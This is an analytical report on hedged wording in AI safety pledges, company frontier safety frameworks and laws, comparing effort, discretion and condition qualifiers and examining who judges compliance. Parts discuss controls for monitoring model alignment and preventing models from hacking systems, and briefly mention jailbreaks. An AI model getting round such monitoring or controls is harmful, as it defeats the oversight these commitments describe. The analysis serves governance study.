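# Hedged commitments in AI safety pledges, company frameworks and law

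## What is a hedged commitment, and what does it leave open?

A hedged commitment is a promise whose wording limits what the promisor must do or lets the promisor decide what is enough. "We will use reasonable efforts to keep the model secure" and "we may delay a release" are both hedged commitments. Lawyers have long written such promises into sales contracts, workplace safety statutes and treaties. They now appear throughout AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, where some critics see them as a way to avoid obligations. Whether they are depends partly on the wording and partly on whether anyone except the promisor is entitled to judge compliance, and it is easy to blame the wording when the problem is that no one else can judge.

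Three kinds of document matter here: voluntary pledges to governments, company safety frameworks and laws. Voluntary pledges are the least formal. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one in September 2026, with "robust internal controls" among its terms. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are looser still, and do not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system", according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its AI models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Frameworks usually set thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk at which the company must add safeguards. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts twelve developers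 that have published a framework since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where companies pledged to write them. The laws include the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California law requires large developers to publish a framework, so wording that a company chose for itself can come before a regulator.

### Six families of qualifier

The effect of a qualifier is easiest to see when it is added to a promise that has none. A company that promises "we will have outsiders test every model before release" breaks that promise if it releases a single model without an outside test. People could still argue over who counts as an outsider, or whether giving the model to the company's own staff is a release, but the company could not claim that trying was enough to keep the promise. The table adds a qualifier from each of six families to this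 promise.

| Family | Usual words | The promise, rewritten | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | "best efforts", "reasonable efforts" | We will use best efforts to have outsiders test every model before release. | Releasing an untested model after trying less hard than a reasonable developer would, say by first calling a testing firm two days before launch |
| Feasibility | "as far as practicable", "as possible" | As far as practicable, we will have outsiders test every model before release. | Skipping a test that was practicable |
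| Open standard | "appropriate", "robust" | We will have outsiders carry out appropriate tests on every model before release. | Releasing a model after no outside test, or after one too shallow for the model's risks |
| Discretion | "may", "as we deem appropriate" | We may have outsiders test models before release. | Nothing |
| Intention | "aim to", "intend to" | We aim to have outsiders test every model before release. | Publishing the sentence without having the aim |
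| Condition | "if competitors do not", "unless" | We will have outsiders test every model before release, if competitors do not release comparable models untested. | Skipping the test when no competitor has done so |

The effort and feasibility versions look alike but can give different results in unusual cases. Suppose a company searches properly for a testing firm, finds none free and releases the model, and it later emerges that a small firm had an empty month. The company kept the effort version, but a strict reader could say it broke the feasibility version, because the test was practicable. "Practicable" also leaves open how much of a burden the company must accept. A six-week delay is physically possible, yet a company racing a rival might call it impracticable.

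An open standard still requires outside testing and leaves only its depth open to argument, whereas "may" doesn't require any testing. Zhu nonetheless counts sentences with "may" as commitments, ranking them lowest on a scale that starts at "must". Plain statements of practice, such as "outsiders test our models", rank at the top because in a policy document they read as standing promises. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) finds that the Act marks duties with "shall" and permissions with "may" or "empowered to". In a statute, a permission can give a regulator a power it would otherwise lack. A company was always free to have its own model tested, so "we may" adds nothing to what it could already do.

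A statement of intention describes what a company intends on the day of publication, so it was true when published even if the company later changes its mind. A conditional promise keeps its full force until the condition occurs. The version in the table is a competitor clause, which lets a company ease its safeguards, or count a risk as smaller, because of what rival developers do. The strength of a conditional promise depends largely on who decides whether the condition has occurred. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, which leaves the state almost as free as if the treaty simply said it "may" withdraw.

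A promise can also weaken without a qualifier. Zhu lists six ways a commitment can come to bind differently, through changes in the strength of its verb, its scope, its threshold or trigger, the actor responsible, how much the company must disclose, and the consequence. For example, changing "every model" to "every frontier model" narrows the testing promise considerably, even though "we will" stays the same.

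### Results and conduct, rules and standards

Contract lawyers sort promises by what counts as failure. A party breaks a duty of result whenever the promised result does not occur. A duty of conduct requires a certain diligence, and a party can meet it without achieving the result. UNIDROIT (2004), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for international contracts, illustrates the difference with two distributors. One promises 15,000 sales within a year, makes 13,000, and has clearly failed. The other promises "to use our best efforts to expand the sales of the product" and fails only if it does less than a reasonable firm in its position would have done, through steps such as advertising and visiting customers. Lawyers call this second kind of promise an efforts clause. It is still a real duty, and under UNIDROIT's commentary a highly specialised firm must do more to meet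 it than a less sophisticated one.

The unhedged testing promise is a duty of result, but it requires only that a test take place, not that the model pass.

Promises also differ in when someone decides what they mean. A rule fixes in advance what a party must do ("within 15 days"), while a standard leaves that for someone to judge later ("promptly"). *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper on international agreements, contrasts "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" with "do not drive recklessly". An AI example of a standard, from *From Principles to Rules* (2024), is that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure". One provision can contain both. California's law gives a developer thirty days to publish a changed framework, which is a rule, but the duty applies only to a "material modification", a term that Zhu notes the statute does not define.

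A duty of conduct or a duty of result can be written as either a rule or a standard. "We will write to five testing firms at least sixty days before release" is a duty of conduct written as a rule. The company need not secure a test, but anyone who can see the letters can check whether it kept its word. "Our models will be safe" promises a result, written as a standard. "Best efforts" is unsatisfying largely because it gives no clear measure of compliance, and a drafter can add one without guaranteeing the outcome.

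### Four questions to put to any hedge

The rewritten promises differ most visibly in what the company must do. This is the first thing to check in any hedge, and pledges to governments have often left it unspecified. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined the pledges that sixteen companies made in several rounds from 2023 and found that all of them lacked conditions for what counts as satisfactory conduct. Even a commitment that defines the required conduct is of little use unless it also specifies who judges compliance, who must prove it, and what follows a breach.

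In a contract dispute, a judge or an arbitrator decides whether efforts were good enough. UNIDROIT's rules favour reading unclear terms against the party that supplied them, so vague drafting is a risk for the drafter. The drafter of a voluntary safety framework usually interprets it too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reviews AI laboratories' voluntary commitments and finds that there is no forum where the laboratories must justify their safety decisions.

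Laws can also let the company judge first whether a duty applies. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take corrective action when they "consider or have reason to consider" that a system breaks the Act's requirements. Lawniczak points out that this duty depends on the provider's belief, which can be wrong. The phrase "have reason to" seems to limit this problem, since a provider that ignores plain evidence has reason to consider the system in breach, whatever it believes.

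The burden of proof determines whether the accuser must show that a party breached its duty or the party must show that it complied. It matters more for hedged promises than for flat ones. In civil-law systems, where the distinction between duties of result and duties of conduct originated, someone alleging breach of a duty of result need only show that the result is missing. The other side can then escape liability only by pointing to an outside event beyond its control. Someone alleging breach of a duty of conduct must show a lack of diligence. For the flat testing promise, the accuser therefore needs to show only that no outsider tested the model. For the best-efforts version, the accuser needs to know whom the company contacted, when, and on what terms, and most of that information is in the company's own correspondence. A drafter can shift the burden by requiring the company to show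 what it did.

A party that breaks a contract ordinarily owes damages. Duball reports that President Trump called the September 2026 pledge "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A signatory that broke it would presumably face bad press and an annoyed administration. Those consequences may matter, but they would be much the same whether the pledge used the word "robust" or gave a number.

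### Firm in one respect, weak in another

Abbott and colleagues describe agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the text defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given a third party to interpret and apply the rules and to settle disputes. Each dimension can vary independently of the others.

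How binding a rule is, how precise it is and how much authority it delegates can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, is binding but imprecise. It forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", and courts have spent more than a century working out what that means. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and expressly not binding.

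The scheme was made for states, but it fits the six families fairly well. Feasibility wording and open standards lower precision, while "may", "aim to" and conditions lower obligation. None of them affects delegation unless the drafter adds something like "as we deem appropriate", which lets the promisor decide what is appropriate.

Effort wording is harder to classify. Abbott and colleagues treat treaty language such as "endeavor" as creating at best a weak legal obligation, whereas UNIDROIT treats "best efforts" in a contract as a duty that a party can breach like any other. The treatment probably differs because a judge can rule on a contract, while treaties usually have no judge. Abbott and colleagues observe that when third parties have little authority, the actors that vague norms are supposed to govern mostly interpret those norms themselves. When third parties have strong authority,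 vague wording gives more discretion to the judge rather than to the party that made the promise.

Grading promises by their wording can produce a different ranking from grading them by how law-like they are. Suppose a company blog post says "outsiders will test every model before release", while a statute says developers "shall arrange appropriate outside testing" and lets a regulator decide what is appropriate. The blog post has the firmer wording, but Abbott and colleagues would rank the statute well above it as a law-like arrangement, because they give obligation the most weight, then delegation, and precision the least. They deliberately leave open whether people comply more with law-like arrangements.

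In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sort the contents of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. They conclude that it requests evaluation of some risks but does not demand evaluation of any. They base this partly on the framework's verbs and partly on the chief executive's power to reject the advice of the company's internal safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee. By that reasoning, even a flat "we will" in the framework would presumably count as a request.

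A precise promise can also be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less than usual. Told to "drive slowly", they would do 40, but a limit of 55 would not change their speed. Similarly, a promise of "at least one day of outside testing" could require less than a promise of "thorough outside testing" if the tester takes "thorough" seriously. However, Abbott and colleagues add that vague wording more often lets people interpret a duty in their own favour, at least where nobody else has the authority to interpret it.

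### Uncertain facts and unwilling promisors

A company may use the same hedge because it does not know whether it can do something or because it wants to stay free not to do it. Under UNIDROIT's rules, judges should look beyond the wording to the risk normally involved in the task. If a space agency agrees to put a satellite into orbit and 22% of past launches have failed, the agency owes only the diligence that such launches require, not a successful launch. A seller who agrees to deliver 20 tons of steel on 30 June faces no special risk, so it must deliver the steel on that date.

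If a company promises to prevent its model from helping anyone build a weapon, a qualifier such as "best efforts" reveals little about its motives, because no honest developer could be sure of success. The same qualifier is more suspicious, though not damning, in a promise of outside testing, which the company can largely bring about by paying for it and allowing enough time. Testers still have to be available, and UNIDROIT's rules also consider how far the party receiving the promise can influence performance. For example, a company that promises a government that the government's own institute will test its models cannot guarantee that the institute will do so.

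Mayer (2018), in *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change*, defends duties that require states to make an honest effort, whatever the outcome. Mayer argues that these duties are more than concessions to reluctant states because they respond to real concerns about unpredictable costs. An AI company that cannot yet say what a proper test will cost could use the same defence. But the phrase "as far as practicable" can also protect a company that knows the cost and would prefer not to pay, which this defence does not justify.

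Competitor clauses are a harder case. They depend on an uncertain fact, what rivals will do, but a rival's release affects whether a company still wants to test its own model, not whether it can. The clause therefore looks like a hedge about willingness. A defender could reply that once an equally dangerous model is public, holding back a second one protects fewer people, so the rival's conduct does change the facts. That argument justifies releasing the model better than it justifies skipping a test, because the test would still show the company and everyone else what the second model can do.

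The two kinds of hedge can become easier to tell apart over time. If testing firms are scarce when a company writes "as far as practicable" but plentiful two years later, the phrase then requires more of the company, while "we may" requires no more than it did before.

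## What do the pledges made to governments promise, and with which qualifiers?

Between July 2023 and December 2026, leading AI developers signed, or at least supported, four public pledges. The pledges leave companies freedom mostly through open-ended standards such as "robust" and by letting each company do its own measuring. They make little use of wording such as "best efforts".

### The White House commitments of July 2023

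Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the earliest pledge at the White House on 21 July 2023, and later rounds brought the number of companies to sixteen. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a law firm's summary, divides the pledge into eight promises. The companies would have staff and outsiders "red-team" their models, or attack them to find flaws. They would work to share information about dangers, guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training) and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. They would give users a way to recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. They would also prioritise research on societal risks and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

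The promise to conduct red-teaming is unqualified, so a company that never let outsiders test a covered model would break it. But the promise doesn't specify how long the testing must last or what the company must do with the findings. A company could commission a week of outside testing, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight promises, as long as it published the results.

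Reports on new models should cover safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities, but only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". A company whose model could explain how to culture a pathogen would have good reason to withhold the details. But the phrase could also let the company withhold the fact that it had found anything, which is harder to justify.

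The companies promised to guard model weights against insider threats in a way "consistent with" how they protect their most valuable trade secrets. This standard measures a company's effort against its own practice rather than that of comparable firms, so a company with lax security everywhere would meet it. A company with good security would have to do quite a lot to meet it, and an employee could check by comparing how the company guards its weights with how it guards its other secrets.

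The largest gap is probably in scope. Promises that mention particular models cover only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". DWT takes this to mean models stronger than those on the market in July 2023, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the pledge did not cover the models people were already using. If "current" instead changes as the market does, a company that stays slightly behind the leader would never release a covered model. The word "overall" could also exclude a model that is unusually good at biology but mediocre at everything else.

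DWT found no terms on enforcement or compliance in the commitments. It noted, however, that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The commitments were to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect. DWT concluded that they offered "some measure of accountability" and might serve as a framework for later government action.

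### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

A wider group of more than a dozen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. The companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France. This part of the pledge is a rule with a deadline, and anyone can check whether a company met it.

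The pledge also contains a promise to stop, which the 2023 text lacked. Each company sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explains how it will keep risks below them. "In the extreme", the companies commit not to develop or deploy a model "at all, if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". This promise has no qualifier about effort, so a company would break it by deploying a model whose risks it could not bring below its threshold, however hard it had tried.

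How strict the pledge is, though, depends on a threshold that the company chooses. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One calls the risk intolerable if a model gives real help to a novice who wants to build a biological weapon. The other does so only if the model lets a novice build one with no other help. Suppose also that both models give a novice real help, but not enough to build the weapon without other help, and that neither company can find a safeguard that works. The first company must then hold its model back, while the second can release its model without breaking the pledge.

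The company also assesses the risk itself. Under the pledge, its processes should allow further development and deployment only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, so an honest but mistaken assessment would satisfy that sentence. The promise not to deploy "at all" refers to the risks themselves rather than the company's view of them. A critic with good evidence could therefore argue that a company broke that promise in good faith, but would have no one to take the argument to.

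A qualifier on risk assessment also weakens the promise not to develop. Companies must assess risks before deployment, but before and during training they need to do so only "as appropriate". A company that decides an assessment during training is not appropriate may not learn that it has crossed its threshold until it has finished building the model. By then, only the promise not to deploy the model or develop it further can have any effect.

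The text puts some limits on the company. The company should explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from "trusted actors". According to a footnote, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The companies' approaches "may evolve", but they must announce changes publicly and give reasons. A company can therefore choose a lax threshold or relax a strict one, but it cannot easily do so in secret, which is an improvement on a promise with no threshold.

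"As appropriate" occurs four times in the numbered commitments. It qualifies assessment during training, the use of internal and external evaluations, the input of home governments on thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with governments and other trusted actors. The last three affect how much outsiders contribute or learn. These seem more important than the hedge on any particular safeguard, because outsiders would be the ones to notice if a company had assessed itself too leniently.

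#### The exceptions to transparency

The companies promised public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, with two exceptions. They may withhold information if publishing it "would increase risk", or if it would divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Both exceptions have legitimate uses, because people can use a detailed account of a safeguard to get around it, and few companies would share their training methods with rivals.

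It is unclear whether the proportionality test applies to both exceptions or only to commercial secrets. If it applies only to commercial secrets, even a slight increase in risk would justify withholding information. Either way, the company weighs the harm of publishing against the benefit, and outsiders cannot repeat that assessment without seeing what it withheld.

Confidential disclosure could solve this, because a government that saw the unpublished material could tell whether the company had a good reason to withhold it. The pledge says that companies "should still share" such material with trusted actors, including their home governments, but it qualifies this with the last "as appropriate".

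The final commitment is to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess risks and check whether the company follows its framework. A company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by publicly saying so, though that admission would still be useful to critics.

No body checks whether companies comply with the Seoul pledge, and the pledge sets no penalty for breaking it. It appears to put the burden of proof on companies by requiring them to "demonstrate" that they have acted responsibly. They demonstrate this by publishing a framework, which is mostly evidence of what they plan to do.

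### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities has fewer signatories and much firmer verbs. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with a senior executive from each of six companies: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Each signatory agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

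1. Implement "robust internal controls" to monitor models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the goals its developers want) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. Empower an internal team to ensure that the controls are "operating as intended, and that any issues are remediated".
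3. Partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. Designate an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee this work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The reported wording has no qualifiers like "reasonable efforts" or "as appropriate". Read literally, parts of it are too strict for any developer to honour. No one can yet ensure that a model will never gain access to a system in an unintended way, and "any issues" includes trivial ones. The signatories may have accepted this wording because they did not expect anyone to enforce it, since a company that feared a lawsuit would have asked for a qualifier.

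The reported wording of the Joint Commitment requires companies to monitor, check, fix and report, but it sets no threshold at which they must hold back a model. In that respect, the Joint Commitment commits companies to less than the Seoul pledge does, although its language is firmer.

#### Whose intention counts?

The external auditor looks like the accord's best safeguard, but its value depends largely on the phrase "operating as intended". The company designs the controls, so the obvious reading is that the company's intention counts. If the company intends a control to scan one conversation in a thousand for attempts to make a chemical weapon, and the control does so, the auditor can report that it is operating as intended. On this reading, the auditor does not have to assess whether scanning one in a thousand is enough.

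A more generous reading is possible because the accord gives a purpose for some controls, such as ensuring that models do not hack, and an auditor could treat that purpose as the intention. A control that ran as designed but let models break into other companies' servers would then fail. The requirement that controls be "robust" supports this reading, since a control that works as designed but catches almost nothing is hardly robust. However, the reported description of the auditor's task does not mention robustness, and the company hires the auditor, so the audit will probably use the narrower reading unless the auditor insists otherwise.

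"Unintended ways" raises a similar problem, because the phrase does not specify whose intention counts. The qualifier has a sensible purpose, since security firms use AI models to attack systems with the owner's permission. But if a customer tells a model to break into a bank, the customer intends the break-in, while the developer and the bank do not. The accord's evident aim suggests that the customer's intention should not excuse the break-in, though the phrase alone does not settle this.

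#### Deadlines in December

The original accord set no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed on deadlines with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls.

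These dates turn part of a vague promise into rules. A company with no auditor on 1 January has missed the deadline, however "robust" is interpreted. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The internal standards could give an auditor something definite to check against, but the company writes them, and may do so a month after hiring the auditor. Financial auditors, by comparison, apply accounting standards that the client did not write.

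Only the commitment to a board meeting is explicitly hedged. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The hedge is odd, since a company can generally arrange a meeting of its own directors. Perhaps some companies still need to find independent directors, but a later deadline would have solved that more simply.

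The statement also describes the controls as ensuring that models do not access systems in "unexpected ways", where the September text had "unintended". The change matters if it was deliberate, because a developer may expect its model to attempt some break-ins without intending any of them.

#### "Morally binding"

Besides calling the accord "morally binding", Trump described it as "almost like a constitution", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports that he argued for relying on it because models are very complex and hard for an outsider to examine. That is a reasonable worry about inspectors, but it applies equally to the external auditors the accord requires.

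Critics focused on the lack of legal consequences. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. The December dates did not resolve this. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but says no one knows what repercussions, if any, would follow a missed deadline. Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary.

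Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. Its text leaves room for legislation and includes the statement that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered.

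The December dates give this defence some support, since they arrived within ten weeks and made several promises checkable. The more important second step would be to give someone outside the companies the power to reject a weak standard, which the dates did not do. Codification looked distant when the companies signed because, according to Duball, Trump still opposed federal legislation. The phrase "it may make sense" also commits nobody to supporting a law when one is proposed.

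### The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles held with AI executives in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private discussions of international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks and published it on 4 December, the day of a reception at Buckingham Palace.

It is not clear who has agreed to the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement mentions only "participants" from these companies and others, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the principles carry no list of signatories. George Osborne of OpenAI said "we welcome" the principles, which is not a commitment to follow them.

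Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reproduces the ten headline principles. Some are statements of opinion, such as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". Others use "should", as in "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". The headlines never name a company that will do something, so they hardly amount to commitments, even hedged ones. A developer can agree that power "should not be unaccountable" without accepting that it must answer to anyone in particular.

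The "practical implications" beneath the headlines are more definite. According to Thesis9, one calls for a way to appeal to a human whenever AI plays a part in the most important decisions, for example in health or justice. An observer could test this by checking whether a hospital that uses AI to decide who gets treatment offers patients such an appeal. It is unclear whether the hospital, the developer or the state must provide it. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, identified this gap when he welcomed the principles, saying that putting them into practice means "being clear about who is accountable at each stage".

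No one checks whether companies follow the principles. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, describes them as offering values and limits against which companies and governments can judge their own choices. Thesis9 sees some indirect value in the principles because campaigners and journalists can quote them at a company that later acts against them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also welcomed the principles, but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

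### The four texts compared

The pledges differ much more in what they require than in what would happen to a company that ignored them.

| Pledge | What must be done? | Who judges? | Who proves? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Red-team covered models, protect weights, label AI-made media, report on significant releases | Each company | No one has to, though public reports give some evidence | Nothing in the text; possible action over deceptive statements |
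| Seoul, 2024 | Publish a framework with thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below them | Each company, with outside input "as appropriate" | The company, mainly by publishing its framework | Nothing in the text |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Run "robust" controls, with an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee to check them | The company's own team and board, and an auditor it hires | The company, to its auditor and board | No announced penalty; "morally binding" |
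| Dumfries House, 2026 | Nothing specific for any named company | Each company or government, for its own choices | No one | Nothing, beyond possible embarrassment |

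## Where do company safety frameworks leave room for discretion?

How much each signatory of the Seoul pledge promised depends largely on its own safety framework. Most frameworks set out a procedure for deciding whether to release a model, but few define how much risk would rule out release, and most leave that judgement to the company's executives.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, has produced the closest reading of these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Overall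 scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 33% for OpenAI and 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from these frameworks for every criterion would score 54%.

Each criterion gets one of seven marks between 0% and 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, a bare acknowledgement gets 10%, and a structured approach with important gaps gets 50%. Scores for broader categories are weighted averages of these marks. For safeguards against misuse, for example, 60% of the weight goes to how precisely the framework defines the safeguards and 40% to proof that they are good enough. Anthropic got 50% on the first and 25% on the second, so its score was 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40%, which tied for the highest.

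Discretionary language such as "we may consider" is supposed to score lower than "we will", but the marks are too coarse to show this reliably, so the wording the study collected is more informative than the scores. For example, OpenAI and xAI both got 50% on the criterion about halting development. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its highest threshold, but lost marks because it did not cover withdrawing a released model. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

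The study scores companies on their published documents, not their conduct. A company could score well by writing good promises and ignoring them, and a careful company that publishes little would score badly. The study's example is xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits) after committing to share evaluation results. The scoring also checks whether a provision exists, not whether it is any good, so a threshold set too high to catch anything dangerous could still earn marks. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

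The 54% figure shows that companies have been willing to publish much stronger provisions than the typical framework contains, but not that one company could carry them all out. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to act on them.

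### Where the company decides

Most frameworks make pausing optional, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less for their commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short. A firm commitment to pause would also need a definition of unacceptable risk, and every company scored below 25% on defining it. xAI's August 2025 framework gave some of the clearest figures, citing attacks with weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks that killed over a hundred people or did more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

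These figures specify the size of a disaster but not how likely it must be before the company stops. Suppose two companies adopt OpenAI's definition, and one releases models that carry a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of such a disaster while the other accepts 1 in 100. The second takes a hundred times the risk, yet both are consistent with the definition. Stelling and colleagues give an example of a tolerance that would set a limit on likelihood, a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage, but no framework contained anything like it.

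Companies also tend to choose their safeguards late. Google DeepMind described "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations", and OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" without committing to them. None of the twelve set a measurable standard, such as letting fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) succeed. Some of this vagueness probably reflects immature methods, since companies can be quite specific where cybersecurity practice is established. Amazon, for example, names the encryption standards that protect its model weights, and scored 74% for its measures against theft. The best score for safeguards against misuse was 40%.

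Immature methods are a much weaker explanation for the gaps in governance. Banks and nuclear operators have used risk officers, board committees and internal auditors for decades, and an AI company could adopt the same practices now. A framework that combined the best governance provisions from all twelve would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%.

Outside testing is often optional too. OpenAI would have third parties test its safeguards if it thought this necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available". Anthropic committed to outside reviews roughly once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the right executives had signed a safety report without checking whether the report was correct. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.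 Without that promise, a company could commission a test and suppress the result.

Management usually makes the final decision. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", although its board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made "the ultimate determination". Naver, unusually, gives final decisions to its board or a risk management committee. An executive's final say would matter less if the framework defined acceptable risk, because outsiders could then at least show that a decision was wrong by the company's own standard.

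### How the wording moved between versions

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them. The table sets out the main changes that Stelling and colleagues found.

| Company and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, notifying law enforcement | Notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI, external red teams | Outsiders test the safeguards | Outsiders "may" receive unredacted versions of xAI's publications |
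| Google DeepMind, updating safety cases | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
| Google DeepMind, who reviews | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind, threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

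The xAI rows compare the February 2025 draft with the August 2025 version. The draft described what xAI (2025) "would" do, but xAI expected it to apply only to "future models not currently in development", so the firmer wording never covered a model that people were using. xAI planned to update the draft within three months but took six. In that time, it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded thresholds in the draft. The August version omitted those thresholds and described its remaining numbers as thresholds and metrics that xAI (2025) "may utilize", which made using them optional.

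The Google DeepMind rows compare version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, with version 3.0, from September 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a model's severe risks are acceptably low. If the company left a safety case unchanged after new red-teaming, a critic could say it had broken its commitment under version 2.0, but under version 3.0 the company could reply that it had not deemed an update necessary. Version 3.0 also removed the names of the councils, which makes it harder to learn who made that judgement. It merged two cyber thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, into one definition without them.

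These edits have innocent explanations as well as worrying ones. Google DeepMind may have removed "2x" because its researchers found no reliable way to measure the speed of AI progress, or because they expected to reach a doubling soon and did not want to trigger the safeguards. Readers cannot tell which from the edit alone. A company that learns its threshold was badly chosen should revise it, and some announce in advance that they will. Microsoft, for instance, expects to revise its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) "significantly over time".

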